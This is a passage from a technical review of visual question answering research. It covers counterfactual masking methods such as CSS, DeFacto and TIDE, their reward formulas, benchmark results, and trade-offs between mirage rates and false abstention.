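$$\frac{\sum_{v_i \in I^+} \exp S(a, v_i)}{\sum_{v_j \in \mathcal{I}} \exp S(a, v_j)} > 0.65$$

4. Remove the critical regions from the input. The remaining regions form the counterfactual image $I^-$.
5. Run the model on the critical regions alone. If "green" is among its top answers, those regions probably contain the evidence, so "green" is no longer a correct answer for $I^-$. The target becomes zero for every answer, which Chen and colleagues describe as "not green".
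6. Train the model on both the original and the counterfactual copy.

For about half of the examples, CSS masks an important word in the question, such as "tie", and leaves the image alone.

The fifth step needs no human labels, but it relies on the model while it is still being trained. If the model fails to answer "green" from the critical regions, the masked copy keeps "green" as its correct answer. If those regions contained the tie, CSS trains the model to name the colour of a tie that has been masked out. The first three steps can also go wrong. In a follow-up paper, Chen and colleagues give examples in which the candidates were irrelevant, or the region with the highest gradient was not the one that mattered.

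On plain UpDn, CSS achieved little. It did much better on top of some methods that already discounted answers based on the question alone:

| Base method | Without CSS | With CSS |
|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 39.68% | 41.16% |
| Product of experts | 39.86% | 48.32% |
| RUBi | 45.23% | 46.67% |
| LMH | 52.45% | 58.95% |

LMH, the basis of the record 58.95%, comes from Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*. They first trained a simple model that received only the type of question, such as "How many". They then trained the main model together with it, combining the simple model's probabilities $b$ with the main model's probabilities $p$:

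$$\hat{p} = \text{softmax}\bigl(\log p + g(x) \log b\bigr)$$

The weight given to the simple model on example $x$ is $g(x)$, which is learned during training along with the other parameters. The product of experts in the table is the same method with $g(x)$ fixed at 1. LMH also has a term that keeps $g(x)$ from falling to 0 during training, which would remove the simple model's effect.

Suppose that $g(x)$ is 1 and that 95% of the cars in training have four wheels and the rest have three. The simple model gives "four" a probability of 0.95. If the main model gives the two answers equal probability, the combination also gives "four" 0.95, so learning that cars usually have four wheels would not improve the combination's predictions. For a three-wheeled car, even if the main model gives "three" a probability of 0.95, the combination gives it only 0.5. Training therefore keeps pushing the main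 model to recognise the exceptions. At test time, researchers use only the main model.

Adding CSS to LMH raised accuracy on all three types of question in VQA-CP v2, but it lowered overall accuracy on VQA v2 from 61.64% to 59.91%. The combination answered 84.37% of yes/no questions correctly on VQA-CP v2, where the usual answer changes between training and test, but only 73.25% on VQA v2, where it stays the same. Plain UpDn scored 81.18% on the VQA v2 yes/no questions. The test questions differ and the models were trained separately, but a model that had simply learned to use the image should not do so much worse when the prior also helps.

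### Whether the masks mattered

One explanation is that the models had reversed the prior. A model that learns to avoid the common training answers will do well on VQA-CP v2 because of how Agrawal and colleagues built it. *Greedy Gradient Ensemble for Robust Visual Question Answering* (2021) calls this "inverse language bias". In one of its experiments, inverting the guidance about important regions barely changed the results of HINT and the image-masking part of CSS. In another, a simplified version of CSS that altered answers but masked no objects or words performed about as well as full CSS when added to LMH.

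The second result resembles what Shrestha and colleagues found with their penalty. When CSS assigns "not green", it sets the target to zero for every answer, just as the penalty does. Some of the benefit may therefore come from lowering the scores of familiar answers, whatever the picture shows.

Using the test set to choose models and settings made this problem worse. VQA-CP v2 has no separate validation set with changed priors, so Clark and colleagues chose LMH's settings by test accuracy, which they state as a caveat. Chen and colleagues also compared settings of CSS on the test questions. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) criticises the common practice of reporting whichever training epoch scores highest on the test set. Each of these choices favours models that happen to suit the reversed statistics.

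Chen and colleagues measured grounding by the similarity between the most influential region's label and the nouns in the question and answer. The average similarity rose from 29.67% for LMH to 33.43% with CSS, but CSS selects its candidates by the same similarity, so this isn't an independent check. Their follow-up paper used a definition that counts only correctly answered questions, and the average under that definition fell from 17.81% to 16.54%.

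The follow-up, *Counterfactual Samples Synthesizing and Training for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021), introduces CSST. Under CSS, a neighbouring box could still show the tie, so CSST also removes any region that overlaps a critical one by 60% or more. It also adds contrastive training. For each example, CSST selects another with the same type of question and the same answer, and makes negative examples by masking the image or the question. It randomly selects two more negatives, a question of the same type with a different answer and a question paired with a random image. One version of the loss raises the correct answer's score on the original relative to its score on the negatives.

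This version raised plain UpDn from 39.68% to 56.55% on VQA-CP v2, but only from 46.96% to 47.25% on GQA-OOD, which keeps its training data unchanged and separates test questions with rare answers from those with common ones. UpDn had less to gain on GQA-OOD because it did only 6.6 points worse on the rare answers than on the common ones. But LMH, which added almost 13 points on VQA-CP v2, scored 3 points below plain UpDn on GQA-OOD and was also worse on the rare answers. Much of what helps when the usual answers differ sharply between training and test evidently does not carry over to a milder shift.

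Chen and colleagues also compared random and masked negatives. They started from LMH with the improved CSS, at 59.54%. Contrastive training with random negatives raised this to 60.74%, masked negatives to 61.13%, and both together to 61.66%. Random negatives therefore produced three-quarters of the gain that masked ones did. The remaining 0.39 points may be a real benefit of masking the evidence, but the experiments used a single random seed, so the difference could also be noise. All these models had already trained on masked copies in the ordinary way, so the comparison can't show how much masking contributed overall.

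### Controls for training on masked images

Shrestha and colleagues recommend that researchers compare relevant guidance with irrelevant and random guidance, and report accuracy on the training set as well as the test set. For methods that mask the evidence, the experiments from this period suggest these controls:

| Control | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Mask random regions of the same size, with the same target answers | Any mask would have worked as well |
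| Change the target answers without masking anything | The gain comes from lowering the scores of common answers |
| Report accuracy on training data and on tests with the usual statistics | The model has forgotten a useful prior |
| Report each type of question separately | The gain comes from a reversed balance of "yes" and "no" |
| Choose settings on separate data | The researchers have tuned the method to the test |
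| Measure which regions the answers depend on | Accuracy rose without better grounding |

In the first control, if the tie is still visible and the target is "not green", the label is wrong and could itself cause a drop in accuracy. A second version that keeps "green" as the answer would help separate the effect of masking from the effect of the label. The same concern applies to current methods that use random masks.

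In the follow-up, Chen and colleagues accept that "other" questions are the most reliable guide. They write that methods such as LMH can score highly on yes/no and number questions by exploiting knowledge of how the dataset was built. On "other" questions, their best version of LMH without extra pretraining improved from 45.54% to 48.69%, a gain of about 3 points, compared with 9 points overall.

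### Later tests of whether grounding helps

If better grounding doesn't raise accuracy, the test may be flawed. In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) argue that a correct answer should require both the right evidence and correct reasoning from it. On a test that enforces this, almost no correct answers would be badly grounded. They classified answers as well or badly grounded by changing which image regions the model received and checking how its answer changed.

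VQA-CP v2 failed Reich and Schultz's test. Among the questions with human records, UpDn answered 14.2% correctly with good grounding and 36.2% correctly with bad grounding. About 72% of its correct answers were therefore badly grounded, which is close to the CPIG figures for HINT and SCR, although the two measures work differently. When so many correct answers don't need the evidence, grounding can easily improve without changing overall accuracy. Reich and Schultz also cite studies from 2022 and 2023 in which good grounding was associated with correct answers, more strongly on out-of-distribution tests.

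They then built a test that is harder to answer correctly without using the evidence. They took questions whose answer is an object, such as "cat", and changed the description of the object in the input to "dog" or "bird" while keeping the question the same. UpDn's accuracy was 40.1% on the original inputs and 16.3% on the changed ones. Only 3.7% of the changed inputs received a correct but badly grounded answer.

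Reich and Schultz improved this result by correcting errors in the training data's descriptions of relevant objects, without changing the questions or answers. UpDn's accuracy on the changed questions rose from 16.3% to 64.4%, and three other models improved by 39 to 48 points. The share of well-grounded answers also rose. Unlike the gains on VQA-CP v2, these gains can't come from reversing the prior, because each question has up to ten different correct answers depending on the altered object.

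In this experiment, however, the models received each object as its position and word vectors for its name and attributes, rather than as ordinary image features. The names were correct in both the changed test questions and the corrected training data, so the models could learn to find the relevant object and copy its name without learning to recognise it in an image. On the original test questions, where an object detector supplied the names and sometimes got them wrong, UpDn improved by only 1.6 points.

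## Training models to decline when the evidence is masked

Once the tie was masked, CSS had no correct answer to train the model on, so it set the target to zero for every answer on the list. Current VLMs write free text, so they can be trained to give a correct response to the masked picture by saying that they can't tell. This is abstention, declining to answer because the input lacks the evidence. Its main drawback is false abstention, declining when the evidence is there.

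Madhusudhan and Yadav (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, put 2,079 questions to three frontier VLMs and found that the models rarely declined to answer under ordinary prompts. When they did decline, it was because the image or text was absent. If the evidence was degraded or contradictory, they tried to reconcile it and answer.

Two recent methods directly train models to abstain. DeFacto masks the evidence region and leaves the rest of the image visible, while TIDE replaces the whole image with a blank or wrong one.

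### How DeFacto prepares its images

In *DeFacto*, Xu, Jing and colleagues (2026) train Qwen2.5-VL-7B to write three things in reply to a question: the coordinates of boxes around its evidence, a short piece of reasoning, and an answer. An automatic pipeline prepares the training images. For the question "What does his shirt say?", it works as follows:

1. Qwen2.5-VL turns the question and image into short descriptions of what matters, here "a man" and "man's shirt".
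2. A region proposal network, which suggests boxes likely to contain objects, and a text reader produce a set of candidate regions $\mathcal{R}$.
3. DINO-X, a detector that can search for anything described in words, scores each region $r$ against each description $k$. Regions that match some description well enough form the evidence set:

$$\mathcal{R}^+ = \bigl\{\, r \in \mathcal{R} \;:\; \max_k \text{score}(r, k) > \tau \,\bigr\}$$

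4. The remaining regions form the irrelevant set $\mathcal{R}^-$, and the pipeline makes three copies of the example.

| Copy | Regions covered | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | The right answer |
| Evidence-masked | $\mathcal{R}^+$ | "Unknown" |
| Randomly masked | $\mathcal{R}^-$ | The right answer |

The randomly masked copy adds the control edit to training. Without it, a model could get a perfect score by answering "unknown" whenever it detects a mask.

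Xu and colleagues could build a training set of about 100,000 images because a detector replaced hand-drawn boxes, but its errors can make the labels wrong. Masking the whole man when only his shirt matters does little harm, because "unknown" is still correct. Missing a region is worse. If the slogan on his shirt also appears on a poster behind him and the detector misses the poster, the model learns to answer "unknown" when the answer is still visible. Some questions have no evidence region to mask, such as "Is there a dog?" when the image doesn't contain one. Xu and colleagues acknowledge occasional detector errors and expect better detectors to reduce them.

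### The three rewards

For each copy, GRPO samples four responses and gives each one the reward

$$R = R_{\text{ans}} + \lambda_1 R_{\text{fmt}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{sel}}$$

The format reward $R_{\text{fmt}}$ is a fixed bonus for filling in the boxes, reasoning and answer correctly. The answer reward depends on the copy. On the full and randomly masked copies, it is

$$R_{\text{ans}} = \text{acc}(\hat{y}, y^*) - \gamma_{\text{unk}}\, \text{unk}(\hat{y})$$

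and on the evidence-masked copy

$$R_{\text{ans}} = \rho_{\text{unk}}\, \text{unk}(\hat{y}) - \gamma_{\text{guess}}\,[1 - \text{unk}(\hat{y})] - \gamma_{\text{corr}}\, \mathbf{1}[\hat{y} = y^*]$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer and $y^*$ the right answer for the original picture. The term $\text{acc}$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, $\text{unk}$ is 1 if the answer is "unknown" and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbf{1}[\hat{y} = y^*]$ is 1 if the model gives the original answer. The other symbols are positive constants, with $\gamma_{\text{corr}}$ larger than $\gamma_{\text{guess}}$. The paper doesn't give their values, so suppose that $\rho_{\text{unk}}$ and $\gamma_{\text{corr}}$ are 1 and the other two are 0.5. For a car with four wheels, the answer rewards are then:

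| Response | Full or randomly masked copy | Evidence-masked copy |
|---|---|---|
| "Four" | 1 | −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 |
| "Three" | 0 | −0.5 |
| "Unknown" | −0.5 | 1 |

Answering "four" scores highest when the wheels are visible and lowest when they aren't. Across the three copies, a model that always answers "four" averages 0.17, one that always answers "unknown" averages 0, and one that answers "four" only when the wheels are visible averages 1.

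On the masked copy, a right answer is penalized more heavily than a wrong one because it suggests that the model didn't get it from the picture. Under GRPO, this can make wrong guesses more likely. Suppose the correct answer is "four", and the model's four sampled answers to a masked copy are "four" three times and "three" once. The average reward is −1.25, and "three" scores above it, so training reinforces that wrong guess with an advantage of +1.73. The reward favours declining only when "unknown" is among the samples. This may be why the full method also includes supervised fine-tuning with "unknown" as the target for masked copies, which would make that response common before reinforcement learning begins.

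The third reward is for the boxes. It uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. For each box $b$ in the model's set $B$, $\phi^+(b)$ is its highest IoU with any evidence region and $\phi^-(b)$ its highest IoU with any irrelevant one. On the full and randomly masked copies,

$$R_{\text{sel}} = \beta_{\text{pos}} \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} \phi^+(b) \;-\; \beta_{\text{neg}} \frac{1}{|B|} \sum_{b \in B} \phi^-(b)$$

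If both constants are 1, a single box whose IoU is 0.6 with a wheel and 0.1 with a nearby tree earns 0.5. A response without boxes is penalized, and the evidence-masked copy earns nothing with or without boxes. The reward makes the model's boxes agree with the detector's, but it doesn't depend on where the answer came from. A model can draw a perfect box around the wheels and still answer "four" from its language prior, which only the masked copies discourage.

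### Results on benchmarks and masked images

DeFacto scored higher than the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B on all 15 benchmarks that Xu and colleagues used for their main comparison. These are seven of them:

| Benchmark | Subject | Original | DeFacto |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | Objects and relations in photographs | 53.2% | 63.9% |
| VSR | Spatial relations | 63.6% | 71.0% |
| VizWiz | Photographs taken by blind people | 54.1% | 61.4% |
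| VQA v2 | General questions | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| ChartQA | Charts | 74.4% | 82.1% |
| DocVQA | Scanned documents | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| ScienceQA | School science | 83.0% | 83.6% |

VQA v2, ChartQA and DocVQA also supplied training data, so some of the gain on them may come from practice with the same kinds of question. Results on GQA are better evidence because it isn't one of the three named sources, though the training set also drew on other benchmarks. VizWiz includes unanswerable questions, so a model that declines more readily might score higher there without interpreting pictures any better. On MMMU, DeFacto scored 56.6%, nearly the same score that *Watch Before You Answer* reported for the original model.

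To test the use of evidence, Xu and colleagues took 100 questions from each of the 15 benchmarks and had people draw boxes around the relevant regions. They then masked those regions, or replaced the whole image, and recorded how often the model abstained. They compared DeFacto with DeepEyes and GRIT, two earlier methods that train a model to zoom in or draw boxes as it reasons:

| Outcome | DeepEyes | GRIT | DeFacto |
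|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, wrong evidence | 11.0% | 11.6% | 5.6% |
| Wrong answer, wrong evidence | 23.5% | 43.5% | 21.5% |
| Wrong answer, right evidence | 1.8% | 30.1% | 1.3% |
| Abstained, evidence masked | 33.1% | 46.1% | 64.1% |
| Abstained, image replaced | 40.3% | 46.3% | 61.4% |

After training on this task, DeFacto still answered 36% of the questions whose evidence people had masked. The table doesn't include the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, so it doesn't show how much of the 64.1% abstention rate came from the training. The paper also doesn't report how often the model wrongly declined questions about intact images. Accuracy on those images rose from 52.5% to 60.8%, which suggests that the model did not start declining everything, but it could still have wrongly declined a modest number of questions.

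The 5.6% figure for right answers from wrong evidence is based on the boxes that the model drew, which may not be the evidence it used. The three failure rates for DeFacto sum to 28.4%. If they covered every failure, 71.6% of the answers would be right with the right evidence, but total accuracy was 60.8%. The categories must therefore leave out some answers or use different denominators.

### Reading the ablation

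An ablation removes parts of a method to find out what each contributes. Xu and colleagues compared four versions of the training, and the first row below adds the untrained model from their main results:

| Training | VQA v2 | OKVQA | ScienceQA | VSR | DocVQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0% | 58.9% | 83.0% | 63.6% | 92.0% | 79.1% |
| Fine-tuning on original images | 61.2% | 42.0% | 82.7% | 54.5% | 51.9% | 56.0% |
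| Fine-tuning with masked copies | 66.5% | 55.7% | 84.7% | 53.7% | 84.3% | 73.0% |
| The same, then GRPO with reduced rewards | 70.4% | 56.9% | 85.9% | 58.4% | 85.4% | 72.8% |
| Full DeFacto | 72.1% | 61.7% | 83.6% | 71.0% | 94.0% | 82.9% |

Before fine-tuning, the model scored 92.0% on DocVQA. Fine-tuning on the original images alone lowered its accuracy to 51.9%, and adding masked copies raised it to 84.3%. This 32.4-point gain recovers only part of the accuracy lost in fine-tuning, though Xu and colleagues present it as evidence that counterfactual supervision works. On five of the six benchmarks, the model scored lower after fine-tuning with masked copies than it had before any fine-tuning.

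It isn't clear what the damage was. On the 1,500-question test, which draws on the same benchmarks, the version fine-tuned on original images scored 53.8%, slightly above the 52.5% the model scored before fine-tuning. A model that had lost its ability to read documents should have done worse on this test too. Differences in the prompts, or in how strictly the researchers scored answer format, could explain the discrepancy.

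The step from reduced to full rewards is more convincing because it takes the model above its starting point on all six benchmarks. However, it adds both the penalties for unsupported guesses and the reward for good boxes, since the reduced version kept only the format reward and the basic reward for correctness. The 12.6-point gain on VSR, where locating objects is the whole task, could easily come from the box reward.

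The table also lacks a version that applies GRPO to the original images alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning on relevant questions about 100,000 images might raise accuracy by several points without any masks. Early work on VQA-CP showed why this comparison matters, since random guidance produced the same gains as human guidance. DeFacto's accuracy gains are substantial, but the experiments don't establish that masking the evidence caused them.

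### Replacing the whole image

Ahmed and colleagues' method, TIDE, avoids the need to find the evidence. It is based on their observation that the ordinary loss never constrains a model's response to an image that doesn't belong to the question. TIDE pairs each of 3,000 training questions with four images: the question's own image, a black rectangle, a wrong image from the same dataset, and a wrong image from a different dataset. For the question's own image, the target is the usual answer. For the black rectangle, the target is a sentence declining to answer because the image is blank. For the wrong images, it is a sentence declining because they don't show what the question asks about.

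The loss is ordinary cross-entropy, averaged over the four pictures:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SC} = \frac{1}{4}\, \mathbb{E}\Bigl[ -\log p_\theta(a \mid q, v) - \sum_{u} \log p_\theta(d_u \mid q, u) \Bigr]$$

$a$ is the answer to question $q$ about its own image $v$, $u$ runs over the three substitutes, and $d_u$ is the sentence that declines to answer about $u$. Ahmed and colleagues train only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added to the language model, so this stage cannot change what the encoder and projector extract from an image.

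An earlier stage trains the projector alone, using a contrast between images. It represents the question as a vector $t$ and each of five candidate images as a vector $u_k$, with $u_0$ the correct one, and minimises

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\langle u_0, t \rangle / 0.2)}{\sum_{k=0}^{4} \exp(\langle u_k, t \rangle / 0.2)}$$

The product $\langle u_k, t \rangle$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The loss does not use the answer to the question. It is log 5, or 1.61, if all five images match the question equally well, and it falls to 0.43 if the correct image scores 0.6 and the others score 0.2.

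The paper also has a theorem about contrasts between images, but it concerns a different one. In place of the cosine, the theorem uses the evidence advantage, which is how much an image raises the log-probability of the right answer compared with a blank image:

$$\mathcal{A}(v, q, a) = \log \frac{p_\theta(a \mid q, v)}{p_\theta(a \mid q, \varnothing)}$$

A model that ignores the picture has the same advantage for every candidate, so its contrastive loss is always log 5. The theorem shows that no such model can minimise the sum of this loss and the ordinary loss, provided the images carry some information about the answers. TIDE instead trains with the cosine version of the contrastive loss first and the fine-tuning loss afterwards, and Ahmed and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't cover this.

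They tried the theorem's own contrast in a preliminary experiment with one model. After training, the correct image ranked first among the five candidates for 93.8% of the training questions they checked, up from 75.0%. But the mirage rate, judged from the responses alone, fell only from 75.9% to 71.8%. This is because the denominator, the probability for the blank image, is the same for all five candidates and cancels out, so the training objective doesn't depend on what the model does with a blank image. The model can therefore get much better at telling which image supports an answer without becoming more likely to decline.

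The cosine stage has the same limitation. On its own, it raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.0% to 72.6%. Nearly all of TIDE's effect comes from fine-tuning on substitute pictures.

### Mirage rates and false abstention

The main test has 1,000 held-out questions from ten datasets, ranging from chest X-rays to scanned documents, each with the same four kinds of picture. GPT-5.5 judged the responses using captions of the pictures the model had received. A response to a substitute picture counted as a mirage unless it mentioned the problem or described what the substitute showed.

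Ahmed and colleagues trained ten models in 15 runs, repeating three of the models with different random seeds. Mirage rates fell in every run, from between 45.0% and 88.2% before training to between 2.9% and 18.1% afterwards. These rates are probably too high, because people who labelled 420 of the responses found fewer mirages than the judge did. Reweighting the human labels to match the full development set gave a rate of 39.4% for the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 11.8% after one of the training runs, so the improvement doesn't depend on the judge.

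The average hides large differences between the pictures. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over four runs:

| Picture | Error | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black rectangle | Mirage | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Wrong image, different dataset | Mirage | 23.7% | 3.5% |
| Wrong image, same dataset | Mirage | 37.5% | 24.4% |
| Correct image | False abstention | 2.6% | 14.8% |

About two-thirds of the overall fall comes from black rectangles, which a model can recognise without using the question. The rate fell by only a third for wrong images from the same dataset. Such mix-ups are the dangerous case in radiology, because a hospital is more likely to attach the wrong patient's X-ray than a photograph of a street.

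Some of these images may also be impossible to reject. A question about fluid in the lungs makes sense for any chest X-ray, and nothing in the picture shows that it belongs to another patient. An audit by Ahmed and colleagues found that, among 3,000 training pairs, only two wrong images plausibly showed what the question asked about. That count seems low for X-rays, and the remaining mirages were indeed most common in the two chest X-ray datasets.

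False abstention ranged from 3.5% to 25.0% across the four Qwen runs, which differed only in their random seed. The runs with the fewest mirages declined the most valid questions. InternVL3-8B's second run had the lowest mirage rate of the 15 models, 2.9%, but it declined 44.3% of questions about the correct image. Its accuracy with the correct image fell from 52.9% before training to 35.9%.

Lowering the score of the first word of the sentence used to decline, after training, cut one Qwen run's false abstention rate on the development questions from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised its mirage rate from 6.0% to 10.3%. At equal false abstention rates, the mirage rates of that run and another differed by at most 2.7 points, compared with 8.1 before the adjustment. Much of the variation between runs therefore comes from how readily they decline.

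A separate detector can also prevent many mirages. SigLIP, a model that scores how well images and texts match, can block any question whose image seems unrelated. Placed in front of the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it also reached a mirage rate of 6.0%, with 25.8% false abstention. TIDE was more accurate on valid images, at 45.4% against 38.4% for the detector, though both were below the original model's 55.2%. With most of the other models, TIDE also had a lower mirage rate than the detector at the same false abstention rate, because a detector can't prevent a mirage about an image it lets through.

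Ahmed and colleagues tested one Qwen run on MMStar, a benchmark not used in training. They removed questions that a substitute image might happen to answer, which left 1,028 of 1,396. The mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy on the correct images went from 56.3% to 56.7%. False abstention was 2.7%. The model had clearly not just memorised its training datasets. But the substitutes were again blank pictures, images from the same category and images from a different category, so this tested new questions and pictures but not a new way of removing the evidence.

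### Learning when to refuse

Perhaps TIDE works only because it teaches a model to produce refusals. To check, Ahmed and colleagues kept the correct image in every example and paired it with questions that no picture can answer, such as who took it or what happened afterwards. The model learned the same declining sentence from the same number of examples. The table compares this control with other variants of the fine-tuning stage, all on Qwen2.5-VL-7B:

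| Training examples | Mirage, blank | Mirage, same dataset | Mirage, different dataset | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Correct and blank images | 0.0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0.0% |
| Correct images and both kinds of wrong image | 21.8% | 15.0% | 1.6% | 26.4% |
| All four kinds | 0.0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |
| Unanswerable questions, correct images | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
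| Correct, blank and random wrong images | 0.0% | 16.2% | 1.2% | 24.0% |

Training on unanswerable questions made mirages more common. The model had learned to refuse certain questions regardless of the picture. Two further seeds gave similar results. The control is imperfect because its 36 question templates are worded differently from the benchmark questions, and a more varied set might have transferred better. LRV-Instruction, another existing dataset, teaches models to reject false premises about a real image. Training on it also left the overall mirage rate high, at 73.9%.

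Training on blank images taught the model to decline only blank images. For wrong images, random ones, mostly from other datasets, worked about as well as deliberately similar ones, although accuracy on correct images was 3.4 points lower with random ones. Training on similar wrong images didn't reduce mirages on similar images at test time, which suggests that it didn't teach the model to check finer details.

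Other training methods can also produce many refusals of doubtful quality. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, trained three VLMs on 10,000 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images. The original models declined 13.9% to 34.7% of 900 test questions. After supervised fine-tuning or ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model, they declined 83.9% to 94.9%. Results varied more with DPO, after which Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 88.7% but InternVL3-8B only 31.1%.

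Some of these refusals also included an attempted answer. In the worst case, a third of a model's responses mixed the two, which gives users little help in deciding whether to trust the answer. None of the trained models refused to explain what was in a picture, but this is the easiest check for false abstention because a model can pass by describing anything visible. Suresh and colleagues conclude that a high refusal rate doesn't show that a model has recognised what is missing.

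Overall accuracy can also hide how many correct answers a model loses when abstention is added, as Zhang (2026) shows in *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*. Zhang started with a Qwen2.5-VL-3B model already fine-tuned for multiple-choice questions and added abstention in several ways, with "none of the above" as the abstaining answer. One existing method, CLIP-UP, lowered accuracy on 5,626 answerable questions by just 0.37 points, but 62 right answers became wrong and 41 wrong answers became right. Plain fine-tuning on abstention lost 140 right answers and gained 33.

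Zhang's alternative leaves the model unchanged. A small classifier uses the model's first output scores to estimate how likely the question is to be answerable, and replaces the answer with "none of the above" if the estimate is too low. With its default threshold, the classifier caught 92.2% of unanswerable questions but also replaced 298 right answers. With a threshold chosen on separate images to lose at most 0.5% of answers, the same classifier caught 74.1% and replaced eight right answers. The accuracy figures for DeFacto and TIDE are net figures, so a model that scores slightly higher after training may still have stopped answering some questions it used to get right.

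### Region masking and image replacement

The two approaches ask a model to notice different things:

| | Region masking (DeFacto) | Image replacement (TIDE) |
|---|---|---|
| What remains in the picture | The scene without the evidence | Nothing, or a different scene |
| What the model should detect | A missing detail | A picture that doesn't fit the question |
| An easier cue that may be enough | The mask | The general subject of the picture |
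| How the labels go wrong | The detector misses some evidence | The new picture happens to answer the question |
| What it needs | A detector and a text reader | Other images |

Replacing the earlier photograph of a car among ordinary saloons with one of a kitchen removes the wheels, the car and the car park together. A model can therefore learn to decline when the picture contains no car, yet still answer "four" for every car. TIDE's success with random wrong images and its trouble with similar ones fit this explanation, as does SigLIP's ability to match TIDE's mirage rate. TIDE also made no measurable difference on HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the image. Accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after.

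Covering a car's wheels leaves the car and car park visible, so recognising the subject no longer helps a model decide whether to answer. Region masking therefore trains the model more directly to check for the evidence. This training also seems to transfer to replaced images, since DeFacto abstained on 61.4% of them although its training copies had only masks. Transfer from replaced images to masked regions is less likely, because nothing in TIDE's training requires a model to notice that a car has lost its wheels. But region masking also introduces a shortcut, because a model can learn to detect the edit.

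Both methods assume that the evidence is in the image. But a user may supply a chart along with text that gives the same figures, and a model should not decline just because the chart is unreadable. *CARGO-VL* (2026) addresses this case with four versions of each training question, in which the correct evidence is in both sources, only in the image, only in the text, or in neither. The model should answer the first three and decline only the last. It should also name the source it relied on, so a correct answer is not enough if it credits the text when only the image supports it.

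All these targets concern the model's final response. A model can learn to answer "unknown" for the car without wheels and still rely mostly on prior knowledge of cars when it answers "four" for the intact one.

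## Rewarding answers that depend on the evidence region

*Evidence-RL* tries to change how a model arrives at "four" when asked how many wheels the intact car has. It keeps "four" as the correct answer and uses masking only to score the model's answers. An answer gets a higher reward if the model's support for it falls when the wheels are masked. The model never has to answer from a masked image, so the training data need no "unknown" targets.

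### From a sampled answer to a reward

For each photograph and question, training goes through these steps:

1. The model writes 32 responses, each with a brief note of the evidence and a final answer.
2. A box around an object serves as the evidence region. The boxes come from COCO, a collection of photographs in which people have marked and named the objects.
3. Three boxes of the same area, elsewhere in the picture, serve as control regions.
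4. The trainer replaces the visual tokens of one region at a time with the average of neighbouring tokens, and measures how far the answer's log-probability falls.
5. The evidence margin $m$ compares the fall for the evidence region, $s_{\text{ev}}$, with the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the three control falls:

$$m = \tanh\left(\frac{s_{\text{ev}} - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}\right)$$

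6. The reward combines the margin with a correctness score $R_{\text{ans}}$, which is close to 0 for a wrong answer:

$$R = R_{\text{ans}}\, g(m) + 0.1\, m, \qquad g(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \tanh\frac{m}{0.2}\right)$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero, and tanh keeps the margin between −1 and 1. The gate $g(m)$ rises steeply around a margin of zero, from 0.12 at −0.2 to 0.5 at zero and 0.88 at 0.2.

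Suppose that removing the wheels lowers the log-probability of "four" by 0.41, and removing three background patches as controls lowers it by 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10. The control drops have a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.033, so the margin is almost exactly 1. The margin is also almost 1 if the drops are 0.05 for the wheels and 0.00, 0.01 and 0.02 for the background patches, even though removing the wheels would then lower the probability of "four" only from 0.90 to 0.86. A high margin therefore shows that the answer depends more on the wheels than on the background, but its dependence on the wheels may still be small. Three controls are also too few for a reliable standard deviation.

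The boxes mark objects, and nobody has checked that each one contains the answer to its question. Questions with no marked object get a box in the middle of the image. Some training questions are easier to match to a box because they include coordinates, for example by asking about the sticker on the fruit at a given position. The training set has 15,314 questions about attributes, counts and spatial relations.

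### Two correct answers with different rewards

In the paper's example of the car with a spare wheel, one response assumed the usual number of wheels and the other counted them, and both answered "4". The paper gives their gates and rewards, and the formula implies the other two columns if both have the same correctness score:

| Response | Correctness score | Margin | Gate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
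| Assumes the usual number | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| Counts the wheels | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

If only correctness counted, both responses would earn 0.70 and GRPO would get no training signal from comparing them. With the margin, the mean reward is 0.445 and the standard deviation is 0.335, so the first response has an advantage of −1 and the second +1. Training then makes the first response less likely and the whole second response more likely, including its description of the wheels. Such cases are common in counting, where 90% of groups contained identical answers with different rewards.

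GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the sevenfold gap in reward matters less than it seems. In a group of two, rewards of 0.70 and 0.71 would also produce advantages of −1 and +1. When all the responses depend on the evidence about equally, small random differences in the margin can determine which ones training favours.

The reason the two margins differ is also unclear. Both are for the same answer, question and picture, so the difference must come from the reasoning written before the answer or from the choice of control regions. If a response has already listed four wheels, masking the wheels should reduce support for "4" only slightly, because the answer now follows from the text. The margin could still be high if masking the control regions had even less effect.

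Correctness doesn't always dominate the reward, although the paper says it does. A wrong answer can earn up to 0.1 for depending on the evidence, almost as much as the correct guess in the example. A correct answer with a margin of −0.5 would earn about −0.05, less than many wrong answers.

### Comparing whole images

Earlier methods also gave models credit for using the picture, but they altered all of it at once. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, examined 200 errors by a model trained with GRPO and attributed 67% of them to misreading the image. Their method, PAPO, usually covers a random 60% of the image patches and adds three terms to the GRPO objective:

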